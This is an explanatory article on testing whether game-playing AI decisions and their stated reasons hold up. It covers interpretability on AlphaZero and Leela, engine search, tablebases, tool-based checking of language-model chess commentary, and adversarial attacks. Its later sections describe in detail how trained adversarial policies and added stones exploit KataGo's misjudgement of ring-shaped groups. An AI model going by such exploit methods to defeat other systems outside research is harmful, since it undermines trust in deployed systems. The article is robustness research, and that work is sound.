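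These percentages also apply to labelled concepts, but the concept behind Qc1 has no label. Schut and colleagues kept only new vectors that could help a weaker network learn and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. For prototypes, they then chose positions where the constraints held along AlphaZero's line. The Qc1 position therefore fits its vector because the researchers selected it for that, and the fit is no additional evidence that the concept led to the move. A good vector also does not validate the sentence "regroup on the queenside", which is a person's reading of the prototypes.

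### Encoded and used

To find out whether AlphaZero's network uses a concept that it encodes, Schut and colleagues amplified the concept. They mixed some of the concept vector into the activations $z$ and let the network finish its calculation:

$$\tilde z=(1-\alpha)\,z+\alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\,v$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the push, and the fraction scales the concept vector to the size of the activations. The test positions were chess puzzles grouped by strategic theme, with 100 positions per theme and a list of acceptable moves for each position. If a theme's vector influences the network's choice in the right way, amplifying it should make the network pick acceptable moves more often. It did, and the improvement was largest for the vectors whose constraints had held most often on unseen data.

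That is causal evidence that the vectors can steer AlphaZero towards the right kind of move. It is weaker evidence that AlphaZero relies on them when nobody interferes, because something else may normally lead it to those moves. For Qc1, removing the concept and rerunning the search would be more informative, because the amplification test measured only the network's first choice.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

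Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of removal experiment on Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They asked whether its network considers future moves when it runs without external search, or only recognises patterns in the current position.

The researchers collected 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a Black pawn has to capture it, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If Leela looks ahead, something inside the network should represent the rook's arrival on h4 before White has moved the knight. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for that representation in the activations for h4.

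Their main method is activation patching. They make a small change to the position that alters Leela's preferred move but hardly affects the weaker network. They run Leela on both positions, copy the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run, and let the original run continue. If the probability of the correct move falls sharply, the original activations on that square contained something the network needed.

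The square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) was unusually important. Patching it in a middle layer reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, the most important other square had an average effect of only 0.55.

The researchers also found a single number that controls how much information passes from the later move's square to the first move's square. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting it to zero reduced the log odds by over 1.5. Setting the 4,095 other numbers in the same component to zero had a much smaller effect. They also trained a probe, a small model that reads information from activations, to predict the player's move after next. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights.

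Together, the probing and the interventions are strong evidence that "Leela saw the rook move coming" is a faithful explanation in puzzles like these. Probing alone would not have shown whether Leela uses the information. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that this kind of explanation applies everywhere. They chose difficult tactical positions that Leela gets right, and examined only one line of play in each.

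In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the work to longer and branching lines. He found signs of look-ahead up to the seventh move, counting both sides' moves, though they were weak by then. In puzzles with two good continuations, interfering with the squares of one often made the network choose the other. The mechanism also varied with the type of puzzle. The component that Jenner and colleagues had singled out mattered most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and much less elsewhere. An explanation tested on one type of position may therefore be false of another, even within the same network. Cruz could also decode the opponent's replies from the activations, but he found no conclusive evidence that they affected the choice of move.

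### When the network finds the right move and plays another

Look-ahead can work properly and still not determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer had the correct move, but the final layer chose a different one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of them, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead.

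When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching and probing experiments on these puzzles, they found that the network represented the future moves of the correct line. These representations still raised the correct move's probability, but something in the late layers overrode them. A chess coach would probably say that the network hadn't found the combination, which is a plausible explanation but apparently false for these puzzles.

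The researchers suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, because its late layers gave more weight to the safety of the player's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats. To test this, they shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network would give less weight to the opponent's threats. They calculated the direction of the shift from ordinary positions, not puzzles. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift led the network to solve 519 more but fail on 129 that it had solved before. Shifts in random directions helped much less, so the improvement didn't come merely from disturbing the network.

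The explanation "the network rejected the sacrifice because it prefers safe moves" therefore has good causal support, although the researchers haven't worked out exactly how the network implements the preference. It explains only the network. Leela recovers the forgotten moves when it runs with enough search, so an explanation of the full engine's choice would have to include the search.

It is also a faithful explanation of a mistake. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate if the player finds the right move, but the network plays something else. Intervening on the preference changes the decision, as it should if the explanation is true, but that doesn't make the preference a good reason for the move. The regrouping plan could likewise be why the network plays Qc1 without being a good reason to play it.

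## Using search to check a contested decision and its stated reason

In chess and Go, a much deeper search can usually show whether a contested move is good without relying on anyone's opinion. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) write that with enough search, the evaluations and main lines of modern engines can serve as an oracle, a source of correct or nearly correct answers. Trusting engines this way is reasonable for most positions but not all, since people have beaten superhuman Go programs with unusual play that the programs misjudged.

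### Searching both moves

AlphaZero's own numbers are a poor basis for comparing Qc1 with Rxh5, because its search neglects the move it doesn't favour. In the earlier invented example, Rxh5 got only about 140 of the first thousand visits, and a strong idea for White could easily go unnoticed in so few. A fairer check goes like this:

1. Play Qc1 on the board and search the new position, then take it back and do the same for Rxh5. Both searches get the same budget, far larger than the one AlphaZero used to choose its move.
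2. Repeat with bigger budgets, for example ten times as many positions each time, and note whether the gap between the two moves settles down.
3. Ask the expert for the best refutation of Qc1, play it out, and search from the final position. Then go back through the line one move at a time and search for improvements for White.
4. Treat the expert's move the same way, by playing the engine's best reply to Rxh5 and letting the expert look for improvements.
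5. Repeat all of this with an engine built differently.

Playing out the expert's refutation helps because a search may discard Black's key reply before searching it deeply enough to show its strength. Engines usually evaluate positions in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). Suppose the search gives White +80 after Qc1, and the expert has a six-move line for Black that ends in a position worth −150 to White. Working back through the line, the engine finds that White could have played differently at move four and kept +60. The refutation then fails, and the evaluation of Qc1 drops by only 20 centipawns. But if White's best improvement anywhere in the line gives −40, the first search seriously overrated Qc1 and the expert was right to object.

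Schut and colleagues print an eight-move line for Qc1 that ends with a knight move that attacks a Black rook and uncovers an attack on the queen. The slow regrouping therefore eventually produces a concrete threat, and an expert who doubts Qc1 can look for the point where Black should have prevented it. But a line that follows only Qc1 can't settle which move is better, because that depends just as much on the value of Rxh5.

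Using a second engine that searches differently helps catch errors that come from one search method. Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, is a good choice for checking AlphaZero or Leela because it uses alpha–beta search, which works through moves systematically and abandons a move once some reply proves it worse than an alternative already found. Stockfish now also evaluates positions with a neural network, so the two methods aren't entirely independent.

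We can estimate how much such a check adds from the earlier example, where the policy was wrong in 16 of its 212 disagreements with the expert. Suppose the deep search agrees with the expert in 90% of the cases where the policy was wrong and in 2% of the rest. The chance that the policy was wrong then rises from 7.5% to about 79% when the search agrees with the expert, and falls below 1% when it agrees with the policy. The 90% and 2% are invented, and the real figures depend on the kind of position.

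### From centipawns to winning chances

A difference of 100 centipawns can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the position. Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, therefore use a formula from Lichess to convert an evaluation of $c$ centipawns into an estimated winning chance:

$$W=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

An evaluation of 0 gives 0.50 and +100 gives about 0.59. A move that takes the evaluation from 0 to −100 therefore loses 9 percentage points, while one that takes it from +800 to +700 loses only 2, because White is winning easily either way.

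Lichess labels moves by the winning chance they lose compared with the engine's best move. A loss of 10 to 20 points is an inaccuracy, 20 to 30 is a mistake, and more than 30 is a blunder. In a level position, a move has to lose about 110 centipawns to count as an inaccuracy and about 376 to count as a blunder.

Many disputes between strong players and engines are about much smaller differences. If deep searches gave +80 for Qc1 and 0 for Rxh5, the winning chances would be 57% and 50%, and Lichess would label both moves good. The disagreement about who stands better would still be real, but calling either move a blunder would be misleading. When Hebbar and colleagues tested whether written commentary recognises bad moves, they left out inaccuracies. They note that human annotators often disagree with the engine about such moves, and often for sound practical reasons.

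The formula also leaves out some of those practical reasons. It gives 50% to every position with an evaluation of 0, whether the position is easy to draw or full of traps. If an expert prefers Rxh5 because a human opponent is likely to make a mistake, the converted score won't reflect that.

### Testing the reason

These checks test only the move, so the stated reason needs a separate test. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) asked strong amateur Go players to assess the moves and explanations of LoGos, a language model they had trained to play Go. The players accepted 218 of its 226 moves. For those 218, they judged 121 explanations correct, 60 ambiguous and 37 wrong. Some of the ambiguous ones were phrases such as "establishing strong positional influence", which fits many opening moves. The players also accepted the explanations for four of the eight moves they rejected.

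To test a reason by search, we can change the position so that the reason no longer applies, then search both moves again. Suppose someone says that move A is better than move B for White because a file is open. In the original position, A gives White a 60% chance of winning and B gives 50%. With the file blocked, A gives 46% and B gives 45%. A's lead has shrunk from 10 points to 1, which supports the reason. If blocking the file had instead lowered both chances by 10 points, to 50% and 40%, the open file would be good for White but wouldn't explain why A is better than B.

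One altered position isn't enough, because blocking a file may also shut in a bishop or protect a king. It helps to block the file in several ways and to make other changes of similar size that leave it open. If A's lead disappears just as often when the file stays open, the test provides little evidence about the file's role.

Sometimes it is easier to forbid the plan than to change the position. For Qc1, a researcher could play the move and then exclude White's queenside moves from the rest of the search. If White's winning chance stays the same, White doesn't need the regrouping. If it falls, the regrouping is useful, although excluding any large set of good moves would also lower White's chance somewhat. It would therefore be worth excluding an equally large set of other moves for comparison.

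### Provoking a pawn

The reason for AlphaZero's bishop move to g5, which prompts Black to advance the h-pawn, is unusually easy to test in this way. The grandmaster put the bishop on e3 immediately (9.Be3, where 9 is the move number). AlphaZero chooses 9.Bg5 and retreats to e3 only after the pawn has moved from h7 to h6. The bishop therefore takes two moves to reach a square it could have reached in one, which makes sense only if the pawn is worse for Black on h6.

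Here the altered position comes from the game itself. The positions after 9.Bg5 h6 10.Be3 and after 9.Be3 both have Black to move and are identical except that Black's pawn is on h6 in the first and h7 in the second. The bishop is on e3 in both, so the pawn's attack on g5 no longer complicates the comparison.

Schut and colleagues analyze the same line from both positions. Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black then moves a knight to g4, which uncovers an attack on the queen. White captures the knight instead of saving the queen, and ends up with a knight and a bishop in return for the queen. Players rarely give up a queen for so little. With Black's pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White is better, but White has a losing position if the pawn is on h7.

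In this line, the result depends on the pawn on h6, as the stated reason implies. AlphaZero's calculation after 9.Be3 is consistent with that, because White meets the same exchange by recapturing on d4 with the bishop, which avoids the queen sacrifice.

But Black can avoid the queen sacrifice by exchanging knights on f3 before playing ...h6. Black does this in AlphaZero's main line after 9.Bg5, and White ends up only slightly better. The grandmaster who saw this analysis gave other reasons for wanting the pawn on h6. After 9.Be3, Black can exchange knights and play ...Nh5 to prepare ...f5. The grandmaster thought ...f5 was "not great" with the pawn on h6, and the pawn also gives White's g-pawn something to attack.

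Search could separate these reasons. The exchange on f3 again produces two positions that differ only in the h-pawn, so we can search both, allowing Black any move. If White wins 57% of the time with the pawn on h6 and 51% with it on h7, provoking the pawn adds six percentage points to White's winning chance in this line. To see how much of that comes from making ...f5 worse, we can exclude ...f5 from both searches and check how much the difference shrinks.

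The word "provoke" also implies that Black has nothing better than ...h6. We can test that by searching 9.Bg5 with ...h6 excluded. If Black does just as well by ignoring the bishop, 9.Bg5 may still be a good move, but its value can't depend on getting the pawn to h6.

### When the altered position is unnatural

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, looked for the shapes that matter to KataGo's value estimate. They took ten stones at a time, ran the network with every combination of those stones removed, and calculated how much each shape contributed to White's advantage. Professional players recognised many of the results. For instance, the network gave a low value to a White stone that the players also considered wasted.

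Other results confused the players. In one game, they couldn't see why one group of three stones should favour White while another group, which shared two of those stones, should favour Black. The first group contributed +1.00 to White's log odds of winning, enough to raise a 50% chance to 73%. The second contributed −1.15, enough to lower a 50% chance to 24%. Zhou and colleagues present such conflicts as possible new insights into Go, but they don't test whether the network's values are right.

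The network may be unreliable on boards where stones have been removed at random. Real games have similar numbers of black and white stones, but random removal often leaves far more of one colour. The researchers found that the network's estimates level off on such boards, and they had to correct for it. A better test of the disputed shape would start from the real position, move one of the shape's stones to a nearby point so that the board still looks like a normal game, and search deeply. If White's winning chance hardly changes, the professionals were right to doubt the shape's importance, even if the calculation correctly describes the network.

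### Exact answers from tablebases

For chess positions with few pieces, we don't need to estimate the result, because a database called a tablebase gives the exact result of every such position with best play. The program that builds it starts from all the checkmates and works backwards. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. The program applies these rules repeatedly until it finds no more wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws. The results follow from the rules of chess and don't depend on anyone's idea of a good plan. Complete tablebases exist for up to seven pieces, including the kings.

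Tablebases have overturned expert opinion. Chess players long believed that a king and two bishops could not generally beat a king and knight, because the defender could use a formation that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published in 1851, with the knight close to its king near a corner. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson computed a tablebase for the whole ending. The bishops usually win, although it can take up to 66 moves. They can force the defender out of the formation, so the experts were wrong about both the result and the reason for it. The tablebase could supply a winning move in every won position, but it contained no plan that a player could learn.

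Even an exact answer depends on the rules used to calculate it. In normal play, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Some of the longest wins with two bishops can therefore end in draws, and a defender who relied on the old formation might still avoid losing.

A tablebase can also test a reason on every position it applies to. To test the claim that the knight's side draws whenever it reaches the Kling and Horwitz formation, a program can list every position with that formation and count the draws, then move the knight elsewhere and count again. A large difference would show that the formation helps, even though it doesn't guarantee a draw.

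Researchers can also use exact tablebase results to measure how often engines err. Haque and colleagues did this and found that Leela errs more in drawn positions than in won ones. If the same is true elsewhere, disputes about whether a defence holds need more search than disputes about whether an advantage wins. But the Qc1 position has far too many pieces for a tablebase, and an engine's error rate with five pieces may not be close to its error rate there.

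### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics can settle such disputes exactly. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether true-or-false values can satisfy a certain kind of logical formula. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. People often had modest grounds for believing such conjectures. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a two-year-old draft that discusses two similar conjectures, both since refuted. The draft's reasons for believing them were the writer's own opinion and the failure of many people to find faster algorithms.

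In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a proof in Lean, a system that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. After that, experts' surprise no longer mattered, provided that the formal statement expressed the intended result. Szeider checked this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it does, with a somewhat weaker bound on the running time. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, so anyone who doubted that 3-SAT would become faster in practice was right about this algorithm, even if they were wrong about the hypothesis.

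Once Lean had verified the result, people looked for proofs they could follow. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler versions, and advised readers who wanted to understand the proof to start with O'Donnell's. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another simpler refutation a month later. Fortnow had learned the difference between checking a proof and understanding it as a student in 1985. He recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that he spent many hours checking every step of a difficult manuscript, but had no answer when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it.

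### Checking an explanation claim by claim

Most explanations of chess moves contain several claims, and some are much easier to check than others. Hebbar and colleagues' ACT-Eval uses a language model to split a commentary into single claims. The model then checks each one with more than 15 chess tools, which can list legal moves, find the pieces attacking a square, play out a line, or run Stockfish.

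One commentary in the paper praises the queen move Qe4 because it centralises the queen, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares to enter along the e-file. The explanation sounds like something a chess teacher would write, but the tools confirm only its first point. The queen doesn't attack b4, and a pawn blocks the e-file.

Hebbar and colleagues tested six language models on 325 pairs of a position and a move. They measured how many of the checkable points were wrong, and how many of the points in expert commentaries the models mentioned:

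| Model | Wrong points, without tools | Wrong points, with tools | Expert points covered, without tools | Expert points covered, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 6.7% | 58.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.6% | 30.1% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% | not tested | 16.0% | not tested |
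| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | not tested | 13.9% | not tested |

Newer models may well do better. All four models that could use the tools made fewer false statements with them. Gemini's coverage fell mainly because it sometimes used up its allowed tool calls and wrote nothing.

Tools made an even bigger difference to judgements of the moves themselves. Of 265 moves, 41 were mistakes or blunders. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, but only five of them were bad. With tools, it criticised 43, including all 41 bad ones. Hebbar and colleagues acknowledge that much of this improvement comes from the model reporting what Stockfish found, so it doesn't show that the model got better at chess.

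The checker also makes mistakes. Four experienced players marked 50 of the claims without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with the checker 69–83% of the time (74.5% on average) and with each other 73–91% of the time. When the checker rejected a claim, the players agreed in 83–94% of cases. When it accepted one, they agreed in only 14–57%, though this range is based on just 15 claims. A rejection from ACT-Eval is therefore good evidence that a claim is false, but an acceptance is weak evidence that it is true.

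On 29 claims that all four players had confidently marked wrong, the checker missed 21% of the errors with its tools and 48% without them. An older grading method, in which a language model scores a whole commentary, tended to overrate fluent writing. Hebbar and colleagues found 451 commentaries in which at least half of the checkable points were wrong, and the older method gave a third of them at least 4 out of 5 for relevance.

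A claim-by-claim check has a more basic limitation for a disputed idea like the regrouping after Qc1, because ACT-Eval's checker is instructed to accept a stated plan if the moves are possible. "White plans to regroup on the queenside" would therefore pass even if the plan loses. But the checker uses engine analysis for claims about outcomes, such as winning material or preventing a move. For a useful test, someone would have to rewrite the explanation as such claims, for example "if White doesn't regroup, the advantage disappears".

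An explanation can also pass every factual check but omit the main reason a move is good. In one position, Black checks with the queen on h4, forcing White's king to g1. Black can then capture on g2 with a rook, which gives check again and opens a line to White's undefended queen. One commentary correctly called the queen move the strongest and made defensible remarks about Black's attack, but didn't mention the capture on g2. ACT-Eval catches such omissions by comparing the commentary with expert annotations. This works when the experts know why the move is good, but a commentary gets no credit for a sound idea that the experts didn't mention.

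### A model that chooses the move and explains it

Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN, a single system that plays chess and writes its own explanations. It connects Leela's network to a small language model. In each round of training, the system explained the positions after three promising moves, and another language model merged those explanations into one for the original position. The researchers used Stockfish to filter out merged explanations whose lines were worse than the originals, and trained the system on the rest. Over seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the grandmaster median of 2730 on the same scale.

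The researchers graded the explanations in three ways. They estimated the quality of the recommended moves from 32 full games against other engines. They used Stockfish to check the main lines that QUEEN gave to support its moves, and counted a move as a mistake if it reduced the expected result by at least 10 percentage points. GPT-5.6-Sol, a general-purpose language model, graded the prose from 1 to 5.

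In 1,000 ordinary positions, 97.1% of QUEEN's first moves were free of mistakes, but only 66.6% of its complete lines were. A critic who finds a mistake in one of its lines has therefore often weakened the argument without refuting the move. QUEEN's prose scored 4.45 for fluency and 3.51 for discussing the right alternatives, but only 2.76 for its use of chess concepts. GPT-5.6-Sol, with an estimated chess rating of only 2071, scored 3.61 for concepts. It graded its own work, which may have raised its score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also beat QUEEN with 3.30. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that when QUEEN wrongly names a tactic or pattern, the error can remain after the merging and reappear in later rounds of training.

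These grades don't measure whether QUEEN's explanations are faithful. The researchers considered whether QUEEN copies Leela's preferred move and then invents a reason. In 1,000 positions with at least five almost equally good moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela's network 538 times, so it isn't just copying. But it could still choose its own move first and justify it afterwards. QUEEN writes its explanation before its final answer, so researchers could change a sentence in the explanation, let the model continue, and see whether it recommends a different move.

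## Errors that search shares with the policy

Checking a move by deeper search is reliable only if the search usually finds the policy's mistakes. But AlphaZero, Leela and KataGo each use one network both to suggest which moves to search and to evaluate the positions reached. An error in that network can therefore affect both steps, and a bigger search may repeat the policy's mistake.

### How one error survives the search

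Suppose White plays a move that loses to one quiet reply. The network gives this refutation a probability of 0.001. It gives an ordinary reply 0.9 and evaluates it at −0.8 for Black, so White seems to be winning easily. We use the selection rule from earlier with $C$ = 1.5, ignore all other replies, and assume that the search treats an untried reply as being as good as the ordinary one. Then:

1. The search spends about 900 visits on the ordinary reply before it tries the refutation at all.
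2. When it does, the network misses the danger to White and evaluates the new position at −0.9 for Black.
3. That looks worse than the ordinary reply, so the search mostly ignores the refutation from then on. After 100,000 visits the refutation has had 4, after 1 million it has had 14, and after 10 million it has had 47.
4. White's move keeps an evaluation of about 0.8 throughout, and the search recommends it.

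The search can correct itself only if one of those few visits reaches a position that the network evaluates correctly. Each visit adds at most one position to the tree. If the network evaluates positions correctly only from ten moves after the refutation, 4 visits can't get that far, and 14 would have to follow almost exactly the right line. Until the search reaches such a position, the evaluation looks very stable, so a steady result from larger searches is weaker evidence than it seems.

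Unlimited search would eventually find the refutation, but a limited increase in search doesn't always help. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, studied artificial games in which players often have only one winning move. MCTS averages the results of the lines it explores, so many harmless replies can hide one refutation. They proved that in the least forgiving of these games, an older form of MCTS can choose worse moves with more search, even with perfect evaluations. The proof requires an extreme exploration setting (about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 positions, when values near 1 are common), but their experiments suggest that the problem is more widespread.

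### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that a superhuman program can have an error of this kind. They trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned from games against KataGo and could run KataGo's network during its own search to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

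When KataGo played without search, the researchers' first attacking program beat it by getting it to pass too early, which loses under the scoring rules for computer Go. A simple rule against early passing stopped that, so the researchers trained another attacker against KataGo with the rule in place. This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting they estimate is much stronger than the best humans.

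The attacker is bad at Go. It played over 2,300 games on a public server and ranked at about the level of a novice, and a novice on the research team beat it. In one typical game, KataGo estimated its winning chance at over 90% before move 10. The attacker built a small group that looked dead, KataGo surrounded it with a ring of stones, and the attacker slowly surrounded the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring. In these games KataGo typically estimates its winning chance at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

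People can do this too. After studying the attacker's games, Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, won 14 of 15 games without computer help against the strongest program on the KGS server. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another Go program, when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the method against several more programs.

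### What KataGo misjudges

A group of stones stays on the board only while it has a liberty, which is an empty point next to it. KataGo evaluates large ring-shaped groups as much safer than they are. KataGo's main developer, David Wu, suggests in the online discussion *Go has been un-solved* that the network miscounts their liberties. Each layer of the network passes information only between neighbouring points, so it may count liberties by passing running totals along the stones. That works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can keep going round and count the same liberties again.

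Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. He had found that the misjudgement went away when he edited the position to break the ring, even if the inner group stayed surrounded. That is good evidence that the ring matters, but it doesn't show how the network counts. Wu also estimated that large rings in danger occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better method.

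### More search and more training

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still won most games. Its win rate fell from 97.3% at 4,096 visits per move to 82% at 1 million and 72% at 10 million, though the last two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

Wang and colleagues also retested KataGo in ten positions where it had missed its last chance to win with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. Those positions came from games against an earlier attacker, which had trained against smaller searches. The final attacker set deeper traps, in which KataGo's last chance came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 for the earlier attacker. The researchers gave KataGo 1 billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost with 1 million visits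 per move, and it chose a losing move in all five.

Retraining looked more successful at first. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. By the following May, the original attacker won none of 50 games even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after the attacker was trained further, it won 47% of games against the new network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

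Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs by training new attackers against each:

| Repair | Games lost to a new attacker (65,536 visits per move) |
|---|---|
| KataGo's continued training on hand-picked positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker and a defender in turn | 42% |
| A vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly | 78% |

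The first two repairs worked well against attackers the networks had already played against. The new attackers mostly used rings of different shapes and sizes, with different stones inside. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's training apparently didn't carry over from one to another. The transformer result suggests that passing information between neighbouring points isn't the only cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is a likely cause, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it.

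KataGo also has a weakness that doesn't involve rings. It gives away two stones for no good reason, and then a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. An attacker that used this won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

Later work has made progress but hasn't shown a lasting repair. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) mixed transformer layers with the usual ones and cut the original attacker's success rate from 70.4% to 23.9%. They tested this from 24 openings that already contained rings, and they didn't train a new attacker against the new network, the test that the earlier repairs failed. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, work on particular blind spots continued through 2025.

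### A correct objection that search rejects

A strong player watching one of these games might say that KataGo's evaluation makes no sense because the group is about to die. The player would be right, even though KataGo's search would support the evaluation. The explanation "KataGo played elsewhere because it evaluated the group as safe" would probably be faithful, but the reason it gives would be unsound.

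In the earlier calculation, the deep search caught 90% of the policy's mistakes, so its agreement cut the chance that the policy was wrong from 7.5% to 0.8%. If the search shares most of the policy's errors and catches only 10% of them, its agreement cuts that chance only to 7.0% and is almost no evidence that the policy is right.

This objection would have been right, but that doesn't make experts' objections reliable in general. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

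### Small changes to ordinary positions

Similar mistakes can appear in positions that hardly differ from normal ones. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, added one or two stones to positions from real games, where they made no real difference to who was winning. In one position, Black could kill a group of White stones by playing at E1. After the researchers added two such stones, KataGo played E11, which saved four of its own stones but gave up much more territory. It had searched 50 positions without discovering that E1 was good, because the network had given that move such a low probability.

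The researchers tried this on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, had played against itself. They looked for cases where the added stones made KataGo choose a move that cut its winning chance by at least 50 percentage points. With one added stone, they found such a case in 84% of games when KataGo didn't search. The rate rose to 95% when KataGo searched 10 positions and fell to 21% when it searched 50. Allowing up to two added stones raised the rate for 50 positions to 68%.

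Lan and colleagues used KataGo with a search of 800 positions to decide which moves were wrong, but this stronger version could make the same mistakes. They therefore forced it to consider the move that was best before they added the stones. Playing an expert's move on the board before searching also forces the search to consider that move, but this doesn't help if the network also misjudges the positions that follow.

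These examples are somewhat artificial. The network's input also includes the recent moves, and Wang and colleagues point out that the added stones make it look as if KataGo had just played a pointless move. Lan and colleagues themselves found that the network relied too much on the last move.

### Fortresses and distant plans in chess

Chess engines can misjudge a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break down. In a simple example, White has a king, a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board against a lone king. White is about four pawns ahead in material, but the game is a draw if the Black king reaches the corner where the pawn would promote and the bishop can't control that corner.

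Searching deeper may not correct the evaluation, because White can move around for thirty moves without losing anything, and the final positions look as good for White as the first one. The evaluation may fall only when the search nears a draw under the fifty-move rule. A tablebase solves this example immediately, but fortresses behind blocked pawns can have too many pieces for any tablebase.

One warning sign is a large advantage that never produces concrete gains. If White's evaluation stayed the same for forty moves after Qc1, but White won no material, advanced no pawns and created no new threats, we should take seriously a critic who says Black can hold the position.

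A different problem, the horizon effect, arises when an engine searches to a limited depth and misses a loss just beyond it. The engine may play pointless delaying moves that push the loss past that depth, or reject a good plan because the benefit lies beyond it. MCTS has no fixed depth, but it can miss such losses and benefits if it rarely visits the important line. In the online discussion *Beyond the Board*, a commenter suggests that some attacks on Go programs work this way, by delaying the loss until the network no longer detects it.

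This kind of search can also miss short tactical traps in chess. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) reports that such traps are common even in grandmaster games. The search in that work had no modern neural network to guide it, so Leela will avoid many of them. Their frequency is still a good reason to check a Leela or AlphaZero line with an engine that searches differently.

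### Checks that depend less on the same network

The easiest check is still to run a second engine with a different design. In chess, Stockfish can find a refutation that Leela's search missed, but it may help less with a fortress, because it also has to evaluate the positions at the end of its search. For rings in Go, this check fails with the engines tried so far, including the transformer.

Training an opponent to exploit the policy is a much better way to find errors that nobody suspected. To check one contested decision, researchers could start all the training games from the disputed position. If the opponent keeps winning from a position that the policy evaluates as won, the evaluation is probably wrong. If the opponent fails, that is weaker evidence that the evaluation is right, because a different opponent might succeed. One opponent won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits against the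 network that had been through nine rounds of training, but another won 42% at 65,536 visits.

Playing the game to the end replaces the network's estimate with a real result, but that result depends on who plays. Wang and colleagues constructed a position that Black can always win by connecting two groups of stones whenever White threatens to separate them. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. In a dispute, the expert should therefore play the side they think is better. If the expert wins, the policy's side can look for better moves, as with any refutation.

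An exact solver doesn't use the network's evaluations, but in Go it usually requires a smaller problem. A researcher could restrict play to the area around a ring and ask whether the group can escape, but threats elsewhere on the board may change the answer. Shrinking the whole board can also remove the error. The attacker made rings only on boards of at least 12×12, so a study of smaller boards could have missed the problem.

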